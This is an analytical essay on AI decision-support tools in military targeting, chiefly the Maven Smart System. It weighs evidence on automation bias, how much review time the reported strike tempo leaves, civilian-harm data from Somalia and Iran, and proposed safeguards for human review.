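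Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, so errors get through in 2 percent of cases. If a new version is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, but reviewers catch only 20 percent of its errors because they trust it more, errors still get through in 1.6 percent of cases. The new version makes 80 percent fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 20 percent.

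All these experiments were short (the median cadet at West Point finished in 12 minutes), so they cannot detect loss of skill, which would take months or years to develop. They also tested individuals with a single task, whereas real reviewers work in teams, get tired and have a superior waiting for their decision. None of the military experiments included legal advisers.

### From detection to approval in Maven

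The Maven Smart System lets users go from finding a target to ordering a strike on one screen. CSIS describes the steps based on public demonstrations and Palantir's documentation. Image-recognition models search satellite or drone pictures and draw a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The object then appears on a map alongside other intelligence, which US Central Command drew from 179 data sources in 2024. The user selects the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Klare adds that the system can then read the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

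The map also shows civilian populations, according to CSIS. But the comparison in the demonstrations concerns the attacker's options, and the steps as described never require the user to record why the expected harm is acceptable. Real operations may well require this. If they don't, an officer could order a strike without making a proportionality judgement.

### How much time the pace allows

CSIS reports that American forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which it calls ten times what had been possible before. It does not attribute the figure to a particular official. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. The first-day figure is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's sworn total of 2,000 AI-assisted strikes in 96 hours, unless the pace fell sharply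 after the first day or the total left out some strikes.

The claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who later co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*. The study concerns the Scarlet Dragon exercises held by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. A cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff of all kinds, not only intelligence officers. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a stronger claim by the then head of the Pentagon's mapping agency, that the small team outperformed the older cell. An exercise can show how fast a team processes targets, but it is poor evidence of how many people the team would have killed by mistake, because nobody dies in it.

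The numbers can still be used to estimate how much time such a pace would leave for review. The table assumes that staff work 12-hour shifts, with half on duty at any time, that they only review targets, and that targets arrive evenly through the day.

| Reviewers | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff | 24 working hours | 70 working hours |
| 20 staff | 14 working minutes | 42 working minutes |
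| One commander or lawyer on duty at a time | 86 seconds | about 4 minutes |

In a 20-person cell, the 14 minutes have to cover identification, the choice of weapon, the damage estimate and the legal check. If three people split the file, each has under five minutes.

This is not an estimate of what happened in Iran, where American forces surely had more than one cell and could review many of the first day's targets before the war. But early reviews go out of date, as the record of the school in Minab had, so someone has to check the targets again on the day of the strike. The short review times are more worrying for targets that software produces during the fighting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that such recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure.

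Direct evidence of how long reviewers take is scarce and disputed. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender program and felt like "a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

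### Maven's early years in Somalia

Maven's image-recognition models reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) examines what happened to civilians afterwards. Shabibi uses the reports Airwars collects of American strikes in Somalia and the people they harmed to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts in the first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

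| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

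Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since its purpose is to find more targets faster, but looser rules for strikes are an obvious alternative explanation. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. SpaceWar reports that Amnesty International found a surge in strikes from April 2017, with 34 in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge began some eight months before Maven arrived, and perhaps half of the strikes in the "before" period already took place under the looser rules.

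The rise in harm per strike rests on small numbers, from about 9 of 64 strikes to about 32 of 153. If the true rate had not changed, a difference that large would still occur by chance roughly one time in four. The counts are also contested. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the whole campaign at 91 to 167, while the American military has confirmed five. That gap affects the totals more than the comparison of rates, unless local reporting improved during the four years.

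Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths, and acknowledges that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role "nigh impossible" to establish. The study supports the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. But the data could not have shown a small reduction, because the change of rules would have hidden it.

A better study would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The US military may not have the records needed for this comparison. In February 2024 it hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, which Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon sent his family a condolence letter. When Airwars asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication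 that it had been, then said the military had "no way of knowing".

Maven's role is known in some detail in only one early case, the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to Shabibi, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected the claim. The software made no obvious mistake in detecting the vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the people who saw the alert mistook the vehicle for a threat, and they had very little time to check.

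### The case that AI improves review

Soldiers make terrible mistakes without software. On 1 April 2018, an American task force in Somalia watched live video of a pickup truck and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. It then killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, having mistaken the two for a man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the military's own inquiry found that the task force had followed standard procedures. Maven's models had been in Somalia for four months by then, but the published account describes people misreading the video. Software that flagged a woman or a child in the truck might have saved them.

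AI could also give reviewers more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, 3 percent is about 14 minutes, so cutting data gathering by a tenth would more than quadruple the time for analysis. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes how, "in a perfect world", people could hand over technical details and concentrate on matters such as legal compliance.

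An army can use the saved time to cut staff or process more targets instead of spending longer on the hard cases. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the gain went into running a cell a hundredth of the size, and in Iran it went into many more targets a day.

The experiments give the optimists some support. The cadets at West Point received advice that was wrong half the time, an error rate that a military would be unlikely to accept in a real tool. If the advice had been wrong one time in ten and the cadets had still accepted 8 percent of the errors, they would have followed wrong advice on fewer than one trial in a hundred. That assumes they would have stayed as sceptical of a tool that was nearly always right, which the 2016 review makes doubtful. There is no public evidence from actual operations that AI reduces misidentification. Such evidence may exist in classified files, and the Pentagon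 would have good reason to publish it.

Shereshevsky sees a deeper risk in the scale of automated targeting, which even flawless review would not remove. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. If human staff find 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 a day, the army can cause far more destruction while keeping every strike lawful. Careful reviewers would be right to approve each one. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest tightening the proportionality rule for such strikes, for example by presuming that a strike is illegal above a fixed number of civilian casualties. That would require a change in the law, and Shereshevsky admits that it could tempt defenders to hide among civilians.

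### What remedies would show

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. At the pace of the first day in Iran, ten minutes per target would take 17 reviewers on ten-hour shifts, and a large force could staff that. A log of review times would show whether reviewers had time to find an error, but not whether they looked for one. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy doubts that time limits and similar safeguards will be enough. Greipl gives the example of software that tracks how people walk to spot threats and misclassifies a disabled civilian. An officer who shares the assumption built into the software about how a harmless person moves will not notice the mistake, even with an hour to review it.

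A second review deals with that problem better if it is independent of the first. If two reviewers each miss one error in five, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 25 gets past both. If both read the same outdated database entry, the second reviewer may add nothing. The second reviewer should therefore work from the underlying evidence, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. A force could review a random sample of targets this way and compare the approval rate with that of officers who see the recommendation. If officers approve 95 percent of targets when they see it and 80 percent when they do not, the difference measures how much it affects their decisions, but does not by itself show which group was right.

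Records of overrides are easy to keep but also easy to misread. A unit that rejects none of 1,000 recommendations may have an excellent tool or inattentive officers. Comparing the record with the tool's tested error rate helps distinguish the two. If a tool was wrong 5 percent of the time in tests and performs the same in the field, it will make about 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Officers who reject only 10 will have approved about 40 errors, or more if some of their rejections were mistaken.

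Planting known errors among the real files would measure review more directly. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted files, their catch rate is about 80 percent, give or take 11 points. The test could also show how that rate changes late in a shift or when the pace doubles. It would need a reliable way to keep planted targets from reaching a weapon. Reviewers who learn of the test may check more carefully for a while, which would itself protect civilians.

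*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) puts training first among its remedies, along with practical guidance on assessing algorithmic outputs critically. The West Point results fit the view that training helps, but they do not prove it, because the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent right in the practice rounds, against 52 percent for the public. An experiment could separate the effect of training from the ability of the recruits by training a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and then giving all of them the same planted errors.

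Comparing estimates with outcomes would test the whole process, including the software, the human review and the strike itself. An investigator would need to know the expected and actual harm, which recommendations the commander saw, and whether anyone overrode them. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use, not only for internal files. The investigator would also need a record of whether AI contributed to the strike. Keeping that record would be easier than Central Command's answer about al-Rawi implies. Airwars reports that the Pentagon's mapping agency already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, and staff could copy that notice into the strike file.
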